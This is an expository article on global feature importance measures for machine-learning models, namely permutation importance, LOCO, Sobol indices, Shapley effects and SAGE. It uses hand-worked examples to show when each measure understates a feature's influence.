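# Global feature importance by permutation, Sobol indices and SAGE, and when these measures underestimate a feature's influence

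## What does it mean for a feature to be important to a whole model?

A global feature importance score is a single number that measures how much one input matters to a predictive model across a whole dataset. Analysts want such scores because the most accurate models, including neural networks, usually have too many parameters for anyone to work out an input's role from the equations. Permutation importance is the simplest and most familiar of these scores. Sobol indices divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs, and SAGE divides its predictive performance. All three methods replace or average out an input and record what changes, and under some conditions all three give a low score to an input that matters a good deal.

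A model here is a function $f$ that takes a row of inputs and returns a prediction. Each input variable, such as a column of a table or a pixel of an image, is a *feature*. Training adjusts the function until its predictions come close to known outcomes, and a *loss* measures how far off each prediction is. A common loss for numerical outcomes is squared error. For a prediction of 20, the squared error is 1 if the true value is 21 and 9 if it is 23.

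A patient who wants to know why a model rated her at high risk needs a *local* explanation, which covers that one prediction and refers to her own blood pressure and age. A hospital deciding which measurements to keep paying for needs a *global* explanation, which summarises the whole model. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, note that most global scores are averages of scores for individual rows. This averaging loses detail. In a simulation in *LUCID* (2026), two importance measures that were proportional to each other over the whole population, and so ranked the features identically there, ranked them differently in 68.6 percent of individual cases.

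### Permutation importance

Permutation importance dates from 2001, when Breiman introduced it in *Random Forests* for random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on an answer. He grew each tree on a random sample of the rows, then shuffled one variable's values among the rows that the tree had not seen. He ran these shuffled rows down the tree and counted the votes. The variable's importance was the percentage rise in the forest's misclassification rate.

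Nothing in this recipe depends on trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, restated it for any fixed model. Write $X_j$ for the feature of interest, $X_{-j}$ for all the others, $Y$ for the true outcome and $L$ for the loss, and let $\tilde{X}_j$ be a value of the feature taken from some other, independent row. Permutation importance is then

$$\text{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j})\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(X_j, X_{-j})\right)\right],$$

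where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data distribution. Fisher and colleagues themselves prefer the ratio of the two terms, so that 1 means no reliance on the feature and 2 means that the loss doubles, but they accept the difference as an alternative, and the difference is the form that most later work uses. The model stays as it is throughout. Only its inputs change.

The calculation can be done by hand for four invented people. The model predicts daily energy use, in hundreds of kilocalories, by adding height in centimetres to weight in kilograms and dividing the sum by ten. It is the best-fitting linear model for these four rows. The last three columns show one shuffle of the people's weights.

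| Height | Weight | True value | Prediction | Squared error | Shuffled weight | New prediction | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 21 | 20 | 1 | 80 | 23 | 4 |
| 160 | 70 | 22 | 23 | 1 | 50 | 21 | 1 |
| 170 | 60 | 22 | 23 | 1 | 70 | 24 | 4 |
| 180 | 80 | 27 | 26 | 1 | 60 | 24 | 9 |

The average loss rises from 1 to 4.5, so this shuffle gives weight an importance of 3.5. Another shuffle could give a different number, so the usual formula, as in SLDS-LMU's *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, averages over many shuffles. Averaged over all 24 orderings of the four weights, the loss is 3.5 and the importance is 2.5. Fisher and colleagues' estimator instead pairs each row with the weight of every *other* row, which gives an importance of 3.33. The shuffled score is lower because a random shuffle leaves one value in its original place on average, and that value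 doesn't raise the loss. This lowers the score by a quarter with four rows, but only by a negligible thousandth with a thousand rows. Height gets the same scores as weight.

### Four ways to take a feature away

Shuffling is a form of *marginal removal*, which means that the replacement value is drawn from the feature's own distribution, regardless of the other features' values. The person of 150 cm is as likely to receive 80 kg as 50 kg, and the person of 180 cm may receive 50 kg. Taller people tend to be heavier (the correlation in these four rows is 0.8), so shuffling produces some combinations that rarely occur in the training data. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021) makes this its main criticism of the method.

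*Conditional removal* draws the replacement from the feature's distribution given the features that stay. Among the four people, weight rises by 0.8 kg per centimetre of height, along a line from 53 kg at 150 cm to 77 kg at 180 cm. The weights have a variance of 125 overall but only 45 around that line. If this scatter is the same at every height, the person of 150 cm receives a weight of 53 kg, give or take about 7 kg, and the replaced row describes a plausible person. Height still predicts weight as well as it did before, so the replacement removes only the information that weight adds to height. The average loss rises by 0.9, compared with 2.5 under shuffling.

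An analyst can also *average the feature out*. Instead of making one random replacement and scoring the result, she feeds the model many replacements, averages the predictions and scores the average. The replacements can again be marginal or conditional:

$$f_S^{\text{marg}}(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{-S})\right], \qquad f_S^{\text{cond}}(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

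Here $S$ is the set of features that stay. For the person of 150 cm, marginal averaging uses the overall mean weight, 65 kg, and predicts 21.5. Conditional averaging uses the mean weight at that height, 53 kg, and predicts 20.3. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) show in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that, for linear models, a kept feature's effect under conditional averaging is its own coefficient plus a share of the coefficients of the features correlated with it. In the example, each centimetre of height adds 0.10 to the prediction under marginal averaging and 0.18 under conditional averaging, because taller people tend to weigh more.

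The remaining option is to train again. Leave one covariate out, or LOCO, which Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, credit to Lei and colleagues, fits a second model $f_{-j}$ with the same learning method but without the feature, and compares:

$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j})\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y, f(X)\right)\right].$$

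The best line through the four true values with height alone has a slope of 0.18 and an average loss of 1.45, so weight's LOCO score is 0.45. (A real analysis would measure both losses on rows that neither model had seen.)

| How weight goes | Average loss afterwards | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle, averaged over all orderings | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| Replace by conditional draws | 1.90 | 0.90 |
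| Average out marginally | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Average out conditionally | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Refit without it (LOCO) | 1.45 | 0.45 |

So the same feature, in the same data, gets a score anywhere from 0.45 to 2.5. Two regularities explain most of the spread. First, random replacement gives exactly twice the score of averaging here, because a random draw adds its own scatter to the prediction. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) derives this factor of two for LOCO against conditional replacement under squared error. Second, refitting and conditional averaging give the same score because, as Ewald and colleagues explain, when the models are optimal under squared error, the conditional average of the full model is the best model without the feature. When the models are imperfect, the two scores differ.

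Refitting never feeds a model an implausible row, but it requires a new training run for every feature. Fisher and colleagues object that comparing two models does not measure how much either relies on the feature. The example supports their objection. The full model puts the same coefficient, 0.10, on weight as on height, and the LOCO score is low only because a different model, with 0.18 on height, can make up for most of the loss.

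### Change in output, change in loss

In the second row of the shuffled table, the prediction falls from 23 to 21, and the true value is 22. The model is off by one unit both before and after the shuffle, so this row adds nothing to a loss-based score, even though the output moved by two units.

Importance measures differ in whether they track the model's loss or its output. Permutation importance, LOCO and SAGE measure changes in loss and therefore require the true outcomes. Sobol indices measure how the output varies and can be computed without them. Fumagalli and colleagues call the first family *risk* and the second *sensitivity*. The choice between them is independent of how the feature is removed, since one can shuffle a column and then measure either quantity. For the shuffle in the table, the average squared change in output is 4.5 and the rise in loss is 3.5.

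### Three yardsticks for "too low"

Importance measures differ in how they remove a feature and in what quantity they record, so we can call a score an underestimate only relative to some standard. There are three serious candidates for that standard.

The *output yardstick* is how much the fitted model's output depends on the feature, whether or not the model is any good. The *prediction yardstick* is how much worse prediction gets without the feature's information. For this yardstick, we must also specify whether to keep the old model or retrain it without the feature. The *process yardstick* is the feature's role in the process that generated the data, which doesn't depend on the choice of model. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, make a related distinction between the fitted model, the learning method and the data-generating process as targets.

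The process yardstick is the least clear of the three, because a feature may be informative about the outcome by itself or only in combination with other features. Ewald and colleagues give the example of two fair coin flips and an outcome that is 1 exactly when the flips differ. Neither flip alone carries any information about the outcome, but together they determine it. In their view, no single score can reveal more than one type of association. Burk and colleagues add that even a sound score of this kind does not establish that the feature *causes* the outcome.

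A feature's importance can easily differ between the output and process yardsticks. Suppose one feature sets the average of the outcome and another sets only its spread, so that outcomes are close together for some rows and widely scattered for others. The best model under squared error predicts the average and ignores the spread. Ewald and colleagues show that the second feature then scores zero on any measure that replaces its values and checks the loss. That score is correct by the output yardstick, because the model's predictions don't depend on the feature, but it is an underestimate by the process yardstick, because the feature does affect the outcome.

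Another of their examples shows the opposite. The outcome is pure noise, two features are exact copies of each other, and the model subtracts one copy from the other, so its output is zero on every real row. Shuffling one copy raises the loss from 1 to 3, which gives a high score to a feature that has no information about the outcome.

Milder versions of the same conflict occur in real data, including an example in Breiman's founding paper. In a diabetes dataset, permutation importance ranked variable 2 first and variable 8 second. A forest trained on variable 2 alone had an error of 29.7 percent, compared with 23.1 percent for a forest trained on all the variables. Adding variable 8 to variable 2 reduced the error only to 29.4 percent, while adding variable 6, which ranked lower, reduced it to 26.4 percent. The full forest did use variable 8, but variable 2 already contained much of the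 same information. Similarly, Ewald and colleagues found that permutation importance and LOCO ordered the leading features differently for a random forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals and explains 90 percent of their variance on test data. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* presents a classifier with about 97 percent test accuracy for which permutation importance marks no feature as important, even though the features must contain predictive information for the classifier to be that accurate.

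When does a score for a fitted model also hold for the population? Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, have an exact answer for LOCO under squared error. Let $f_0$ be the ideal predictor with all the features and $f_{0,-j}$ the ideal predictor without feature $j$. Then

$$\text{LOCO}_j^{\text{fitted}} - \text{LOCO}_j^{\text{ideal}} = \lVert f_{-j} - f_{0,-j} \rVert^2 - \lVert f - f_0 \rVert^2,$$

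where each term on the right is a fitted model's average squared distance from its ideal. The fitted score comes out too low whenever the full model falls further short of its ideal than the reduced model does. That could well happen if the feature's contribution is hard to learn: the full model misses part of it, while the reduced model never had to try. In Zhao and Williamson's simulations the fitted and population versions agreed most closely when the learning method suited the process behind the data. In their analysis of how sensitive HIV strains are to an antibody, both versions put the same three groups of features among the highest-ranked.

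A claim that a measure underestimates a feature's influence is definite only if it specifies what kind of influence is meant. In the example, weight's LOCO score is 0.45. This is low as a measure of weight's effect on the model's output, because weight's own term in the model, a tenth of a unit per kilogram, has a variance of 1.25 across the four people, nearly three times the score. But if influence means value for prediction, with retraining allowed, the score is exactly right, because the error rises by 0.45 when the model is retrained without weight.

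## How do Sobol indices divide a model's output variance among its features?

Engineers used Sobol indices to study physical simulators long before machine-learning researchers paid them much attention. A flood simulator, for example, has inputs such as river flow that nobody knows exactly, and engineers want to know how much of the spread in the predicted water level comes from each input. In the terms of the previous section, Sobol indices measure influence by the output yardstick.

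### Splitting the output into parts

Take a model $f$ with $d$ features, and suppose that the features are statistically independent, so that the value of one carries no information about the others. The decomposition builds the output up in steps. It starts with the average output over all rows, $f_0 = \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. For each feature it then adds the amount by which the average output shifts once we know that feature's value:

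$$f_j(x_j) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_j = x_j] - f_0.$$

For each pair of features it adds whatever the pair explains beyond the two separate shifts:

$$f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_j = x_j, X_k = x_k] - f_j(x_j) - f_k(x_k) - f_0.$$

We define the parts for triples and larger sets in the same way, up to the full set of $d$ features. The last part is whatever remains of $f$ after subtracting all the others, so the parts add up exactly to the model's output.

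This decomposition is useful because each part averages to zero over any one of its own features. When we average $f_{jk}$ over $X_k$ with $X_j$ held fixed, the first term becomes $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_j = x_j]$, the term $f_k$ averages to zero, and what is left cancels. The term $f_k$ averages to zero here only because the features are independent, so the distribution of $X_k$ is the same at every value of $X_j$.

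Now multiply two different parts together. At least one feature appears in one part and not in the other, and averaging over that feature first gives zero. All the covariances between parts therefore vanish, and the variances simply add:

$$\text{Var}(f(X)) = \sum_{u \neq \emptyset} \sigma_u^2, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \text{Var}(f_u(X_u)),$$

where $u$ runs over all groups of features. Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, traces the decomposition to Hoeffding's work of 1948. Sobol built his indices on it in 1993.

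### First-order and total indices

The *first-order index* of a feature is the share of the output variance that the feature explains alone. The *total index* adds every interaction in which the feature takes part:

$$S_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\text{Var}(f)} = \frac{\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_j])}{\text{Var}(f)}, \qquad T_j = \frac{\sum_{u \ni j} \sigma_u^2}{\text{Var}(f)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(f \mid X_{-j})]}{\text{Var}(f)}.$$

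The last expression for $T_j$ is the variance that remains, on average, when all the other features are fixed. Fixing them removes every component that doesn't involve feature $j$ and leaves the rest. Homma and Saltelli proposed the total index in 1996 because the first-order index captures no interactions (*Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, 2024). The difference $T_j - S_j$ is the share of variance due to interactions involving feature $j$.

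First-order indices add up to at most 1, while total indices add up to at least 1 because an interaction between two features counts toward both of their totals. Either sum equals 1 only if the model is additive, meaning it has no interactions.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, treat a feature as important if its first-order index is large and as unimportant if its total index is small. This rule doesn't work in reverse, because a feature with a small first-order index may still have a large effect through interactions.

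The simplest example is a model that multiplies two independent features, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. (This is the example of two coin flips from the previous section in another notation.) The output $X_1 X_2$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Knowing the value of either feature alone leaves the output's mean at 0, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ are zero everywhere and all the variance comes from $f_{12}$. The first-order indices are therefore both 0, and the total indices are both 1. Changing either feature always flips the sign of the output, so if we measure influence by changes in the output, a first-order index of zero is the most severe underestimate possible.

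Interactions can dominate in real data too. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) describes an application of Sobol indices to a project in which many research teams tested one hypothesis on the same data and reached different results. Most of the variation in the results came from interactions between the teams' analytical decisions. Ruess, who proposes variance-based indices as a test of fairness in automated decisions, cites a discrimination suit by Black women that failed because the employer had hired women, all of them white. An audit that checks gender and ethnicity separately could miss a rule that disadvantages only Black women. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), which applies both Sobol indices to neural image classifiers, notes that many methods for explaining such models, like the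 first-order index, estimate only what a feature contributes alone.

### Estimating the indices by swapping a column

The decomposition of a model with $d$ features has $2^d$ parts, counting the constant. *Sensitivity analysis-guided model reduction of a mathematical model of pembrolizumab therapy* (2025) states that computing the full set of indices takes $2^d$ integrals, which is more than a billion for 30 features. The first-order and total indices can be computed without computing the individual parts.

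The usual estimator draws two independent samples, $A$ and $B$, with $N$ rows each. For feature $j$, it makes a hybrid sample by copying $A$ and replacing column $j$ with column $j$ of $B$. Owen and Prieur call such estimators "pick-freeze" methods because they freeze some inputs and pick new values for the others.

A row of $A$ and the matching hybrid row differ only in feature $j$. Given the values that they share, their two outputs are independent draws from the same distribution, and the average squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance. Half the average squared difference therefore estimates $\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(f \mid X_{-j})]$, the numerator of the total index:

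$$\hat{T}_j = \frac{1}{2N\,\widehat{\text{Var}}(f)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( f(a_i) - f(a_i^{(j)}) \right)^2,$$

where $a_i$ is a row of $A$ and $a_i^{(j)}$ is the hybrid row. A row of $B$ and the matching hybrid row, on the other hand, have *only* feature $j$ in common. Whatever makes their outputs rise and fall together must come from that feature alone, so the covariance between the two outputs estimates $\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_j])$, the numerator of the first-order index.

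We can check these estimates on the product model. Let the row from $A$ be $(a_1, a_2)$ and the row from $B$ be $(b_1, b_2)$, so the hybrid row for the first feature is $(b_1, a_2)$. The outputs for the $A$ row and the hybrid row are equal half the time and differ by 2 the other half, so their average squared difference is 2. Half of that is 1, the correct total index. The product of the outputs for the $B$ row and the hybrid row is $b_2 a_2$, which averages to 0, the correct first-order index.

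All the features share samples $A$ and $B$, and each feature needs one additional hybrid sample, so the model runs $N(d+2)$ times. In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) computed Sobol indices for a small network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. They tried sample sizes from 128 to 65,536 points, and the estimates settled gradually. If 65,536 is the value of $N$, the first-order and total indices took 655,360 runs, which is not much work for a network with ten hidden units. With the same $N$, a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, which has 3,072 input values, would take about 200 million runs. Miao and Matveev consider the method practically impossible for large image networks.

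The Sobol indices picked out useful features, ranking glucose, body mass index and age highest. A network retrained on these three and insulin reached about 80 percent accuracy on 200 test patients, compared with 82.5 percent for the full network, a difference of about five patients. A network trained on the other four features reached 69 percent. Any study of this design calls for caution because quasi-random points normally cover each feature's range independently of the others, whereas among real patients age and number of pregnancies tend to rise together.

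### Permutation importance is twice the total index

Copying a column from another sample has nearly the same effect as shuffling it. The total index measures the resulting change in the model's output, while permutation importance measures the resulting rise in loss. The two agree up to a constant under two conditions.

Suppose that the model equals the true regression function, so that $Y = f(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages to zero whatever the features' values. Write $\tilde{X}$ for a row whose feature $j$ comes from another, independent row. The error after replacement is

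$$Y - f(\tilde{X}) = \varepsilon + \left( f(X) - f(\tilde{X}) \right).$$

Square both sides and average. The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero, and the term $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2]$ is the loss before replacement, which permutation importance subtracts. What remains is the average squared change in output. If the features are also independent, then $X_j$ and its replacement are two draws from the same distribution given all the other features, and the argument from the column swap applies again:

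$$\text{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( f(X) - f(\tilde{X}) \right)^2 \right] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(f \mid X_{-j})] = 2\,\text{Var}(f)\,T_j.$$

In *MDA for random forests*, Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) credit this link to Gregorutti's 2015 work and prove it for random forests as the sample grows. They also found that popular software packages implement three versions of permutation importance, two of which converge to the formula above. The third, available in the R package randomForestSRC, shuffles separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before scoring them. It converges to half that value, because averaging removes the variation from a single random draw.

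So with independent features and an accurate model, permutation importance doesn't miss interactions. In the product model, each feature scores 2, although the output variance is only 1. The two scores add up to four times that variance, so they can't be read as shares. When the model differs from the true regression function, the cross term need not vanish. The total index still describes the model's output correctly, but permutation importance can deviate from it in either direction.

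### Shapley effects

First-order indices leave out interactions, while total indices count each interaction once for every feature in it. *Shapley effects* split the variance from each interaction among the features involved. They are based on a method from game theory that Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a team earns among its players. Owen applied it to output variance in 2014, treating features as the players. Song and colleagues, who introduced the name "Shapley effects", argued in 2016 for using them with dependent inputs.

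The first step is to decide what a group of features $u$ is worth. Owen used the share of variance that the group explains, $v(u) = \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_u]) / \text{Var}(f)$. The Shapley effect is then

$$\text{Sh}_j = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{u \subseteq -j} \binom{d-1}{|u|}^{-1} \left( v(u \cup \{j\}) - v(u) \right),$$

where $|u|$ is the number of features in $u$ and the sum covers all groups without feature $j$. In words: add the features one at a time, note how much the explained share rises when feature $j$ joins, and average over all possible orders. In the product model there are two orders. If $X_1$ comes first it adds nothing, and if it comes second it adds everything, so its Shapley effect is one half. So is that of $X_2$.

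Owen and Prieur list four properties that only the Shapley value satisfies together: the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never adds anything gets zero, and a feature's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each. Song and colleagues showed that valuing a group by the variance that remains when all the features outside it are fixed gives the same Shapley effects.

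For independent features the formula simplifies a great deal. The component $\sigma_u^2$ enters the explained variance only when the last member of $u$ joins, and each of the $|u|$ members is equally likely to be last. Each member therefore gets an equal part:

$$\text{Sh}_j = \frac{1}{\text{Var}(f)} \sum_{u \ni j} \frac{\sigma_u^2}{|u|}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad S_j \le \text{Sh}_j \le T_j.$$

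*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) examines a model whose variance comes only from an interaction, and calls an equal split of that variance more logical than the Sobol indices' treatment of it. However, an equal split can give an influential feature a small Shapley effect. In a product of fifty independent features, each $+1$ or $-1$, every feature has a Shapley effect of only 0.02, yet its total index is 1 and flipping it always flips the output. This contradicts Iooss and Prieur (2017), who in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* take a Shapley effect close to zero to mean that a feature makes no significant contribution to the output variance, through interactions or otherwise. SAGE, covered in the next section, applies the same sharing rule to predictive performance.

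Shapley effects also take a lot of computation, because their definition involves every group of features. Analysts can sample feature orders at random instead of going through them all, but Iooss and Prieur still used about 730,000 model runs for a function of three correlated inputs. When each run is slow, they recommend replacing the model with a fast, accurate approximation. In their test, an approximation built from 200 runs, with a predictivity score of 0.98 out of 1, gave satisfactory Shapley effects, but precision fell quickly for those built from 100 and 50 runs.

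### The Ishigami function

Iooss and Prieur call the Ishigami function the most used analytical test function in sensitivity analysis. It has three independent inputs, each uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$:

$$f(X) = \sin X_1 + a \sin^2 X_2 + b\,X_3^4 \sin X_1, \qquad a = 7,\; b = 0.1.$$

The third input appears only as a multiplier of $\sin X_1$. With $X_1 = \pi/2$ and $X_2 = 0$, moving $X_3$ from 0 to $\pi$ raises the output from 1 to about 10.7. With $X_1 = -\pi/2$, the same move lowers it from $-1$ to about $-10.7$. These effects cancel when averaged over $X_1$, so $f_3$ is zero.

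The remaining parts come straight from the definitions. The average of $X_3^4$ is $\pi^4/5$, or about 19.5, so on average $\sin X_1$ has a multiplier of $1 + 0.1 \times 19.5$, or 2.95. This gives:

- $f_1 = 2.95 \sin X_1$, with a variance of $2.95^2/2$, or about 4.35.
- $f_2 = 7(\sin^2 X_2 - \tfrac{1}{2})$, with a variance of $49/8$, or about 6.13.
- $f_{13} = 0.1\,(X_3^4 - \pi^4/5) \sin X_1$, with a variance of about 3.37.

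The other parts are zero, and the total variance is about 13.84. Dividing by this total gives the indices. The last column shows permutation importance, calculated from its formula for a model that has learned the function perfectly.

| Input | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.314 | 0.558 | 0.436 | 15.44 |
| $X_2$ | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.442 | 12.25 |
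| $X_3$ | 0 | 0.244 | 0.122 | 6.75 |
| Sum | 0.756 | 1.244 | 1 | 34.44 |

The top-ranked feature depends on the measure. $X_2$ ranks first by the first-order index and, very narrowly, by the Shapley effect, while $X_1$ ranks first by the total index and permutation importance. These values are exact up to rounding, so the disagreement is not due to estimation error.

The first-order and total rankings suit different decisions. If we could measure only one input exactly, $X_2$ would be the best choice, because knowing it removes 44 percent of the output variance on average, compared with 31 percent for $X_1$. Iooss and Prieur call choosing such an input *factors prioritization*. They call the search for inputs that can be set to a constant without losing information about the output *factors fixing*. When the inputs are independent, the total index identifies the ones that can be fixed. Fixing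 $X_3$ because its first-order index is zero would lose nearly a quarter of the variance.

### What goes wrong when features are correlated

The discussion so far has assumed independent features, which real datasets rarely have. In the previous section's example of four people, height and weight have a correlation of 0.8. The model gives each feature a coefficient of 0.10, and its output has a variance of 4.5. We again assume that the average of each feature changes linearly with the value of the other.

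The decomposition still produces parts that add up to the output, but the parts are correlated. Conditional averaging gives height a part of 0.18 per centimetre and weight a part of 0.18 per kilogram. Together they overshoot the output, so the decomposition adds a correction of $-0.08$ per centimetre and per kilogram. This correction is the formula's interaction term, though the model is a plain sum and has no interaction. The three parts have variances of 4.05, 4.05 and 2.88, which add up to 10.98, while the output's variance is only 4.5. Owen and Prieur make the same point with a linear function of two correlated normal variables.

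One can still compute the indices from their conditional formulas, which give each feature a first-order index of 0.90 and a total index of 0.10. With independent features, a feature's first-order index cannot exceed its total index, and the two are equal if the model is additive. Here the first-order indices add up to 1.8 and the total indices to 0.2, so neither set divides the variance among the features.

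Both numbers still have a meaning. Weight's first-order index is high because weight also carries information about height. Its total index covers only what weight adds once height is known, and 0.10 of the output variance of 4.5 is 0.45, the same as weight's LOCO score. This match is expected. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) extends the total index from variance to any loss and finds that several refitting methods all aim to estimate this extended index. However, the total index can be misleading as a measure of how much the model relies on a feature. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that it can rank a feature with a tiny coefficient above two with large ones. The total index also falls to zero for exact duplicates, as a later section explains.

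The link with permutation importance breaks as well. Bénard and colleagues show that the usual versions then converge to a sum of three terms, which are easy to work out for weight:

- The total index times the variance, which is 0.45 here.
- The same quantity computed as if weight were independent of height. For an additive model this is the variance of the feature's own term, 1.25.
- The average squared gap between two predictions for a person of given height, one averaged over weights typical of that height and the other over all weights. This is 0.80.

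The three terms add up to 2.5, which is weight's permutation importance averaged over all shuffles. Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for the third term, which is zero when the features are independent. For additive models, the three terms always add up to twice the variance of the feature's own term in the model, but there is no such simple rule for models with interactions.

Some statisticians have tried to repair the decomposition by requiring only that the part for each group of features be uncorrelated with the parts for smaller groups within it. Owen and Prieur object that this method requires every combination of individually possible values to be jointly possible. Its exact condition is stricter, and even correlated normal variables fail it. They also object that the method can give negative importance to a feature the model uses, ranking it below an unused feature,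 which scores zero. Impossible combinations cause trouble for the column swap too. If two features only take the values (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), then whenever the first is 1, there is no other value to pick for the second.

Shapley effects avoid these problems. They require only the variance that each group of features explains, they are never negative, and they always add up to 1. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) depicts the variance that two correlated features explain as two overlapping circles. In the height and weight example, 0.10 belongs to height alone, 0.10 to weight alone and 0.80 to the overlap. The first-order index counts the overlap in full for both features, and the total index counts it for neither. The Shapley effect gives half of it to each, so height and weight get 0.5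 each.

When features are correlated, a Shapley effect is no longer guaranteed to lie between the first-order and total indices. Iooss and Prieur found that it still does for a linear model with two correlated normal features, though the first-order index may be the larger of the two. With an interaction, the Shapley effect can exceed both. Their example is the model $X_1 + X_2 X_3$, where all three features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1 and only $X_1$ and $X_3$ are correlated. At a correlation of 0.7, $X_3$ has a first-order index of 0.245, a total index of 0.255 and a Shapley effect of 0.291, because the Shapley effect includes a share of both the correlation and the interaction.

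A feature that the model ignores can also have a positive Shapley effect. If the output is $X_1$, and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with it, then $X_2$ has a Shapley effect of 0.32 and a total index of 0. The Shapley effect is too high if influence means how much changing a feature changes the output, since changing $X_2$ never does. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, count this among the measure's known limitations and note that it has prompted work on new indices. They add that a Shapley effect can't distinguish interaction from dependence, so a score of 0.3 may come from either.

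## How does SAGE divide a model's predictive performance among its features?

Shapley effects divide the variance of a model's output among its features, regardless of how accurate that output is. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) uses the same rule to divide the model's predictive performance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) proposed it for models of any kind in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. SLDS LMU's *Shapley Additive Global Importance (SAGE)* lists two similar earlier proposals, one from 2018 and one from 2007. The 2007 method trains a new model for every set of features, whereas SAGE keeps a single trained model and simulates the absence of features.

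### What a set of features is worth

Suppose that the model may see only the features in a set $S$. Most models can't run with gaps in their input, so SAGE uses a *restricted model*, $f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, which is the conditional average from the first section. When $S$ contains every feature, the restricted model is the original model. When $S$ is empty, it makes the same prediction for every row, the mean prediction $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. The value of a set is the amount by which its features reduce the average loss below that of the mean prediction:

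$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f_\emptyset)] - \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f_S(X_S))].$$

Covert and colleagues justify the conditional average by showing that, of all the functions that use only the features in $S$, it is the closest to the full model in squared distance. They prove a similar result for classifiers. They call it the conservative choice because a cruder substitute might exaggerate how much performance drops when a feature is removed.

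The SAGE value of feature $j$ is its Shapley value for this $v$:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq -j} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left( v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \right).$$

As with Shapley effects, this is the feature's average gain over all possible orders.

### A model with three features, worked by hand

SLDS LMU use an example small enough that we can list every subset of features. Three independent features each equal $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. (Their version has a fourth feature with no role.) The outcome is $X_1 X_2 + X_3$ plus noise with variance 1, and the model predicts exactly $X_1 X_2 + X_3$. The loss is squared error.

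| Features in the set | Restricted model's prediction | Average loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| $X_1$ | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | $X_3$ | 2 | 1 |
| $X_1, X_2$ | $X_1 X_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| $X_1, X_3$ | $X_3$ | 2 | 1 |
| $X_2, X_3$ | $X_3$ | 2 | 1 |
| $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | $X_1 X_2 + X_3$ | 1 | 2 |

$X_3$ adds 1 whenever it is added to the set, so its SAGE value is 1. $X_1$ adds 1 if $X_2$ is already in the set and nothing otherwise. $X_2$ comes before $X_1$ in three of the six possible orders, so the SAGE value of $X_1$ is 0.5. The SAGE value of $X_2$ is also 0.5, by the same argument.

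Permutation importance gives all three features a score of 2. SLDS LMU object that $X_3$ alone contributes as much as $X_1$ and $X_2$ together. Shuffling $X_1$ destroys the product, so shuffling $X_2$ afterwards doesn't reduce performance any further, but permutation importance attributes the full loss of performance to each of them.

Covert and colleagues sort older measures by the sets they examine. Some measures remove one feature from the full set, which here would give values of 1, 1 and 1 under averaging. These add up to 3, more than the total of 2. Others add one feature to the empty set, which gives 0, 0 and 1. SAGE also uses every set in between. Covert and colleagues show that adding up the SAGE values of the features in a set gives the best additive approximation to the set's value, under a particular weighting of the sets. The approximation is exact for $X_1$ and $X_2$ together,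 but it gives 1.5 for $X_1$ and $X_3$, whose actual value is 1.

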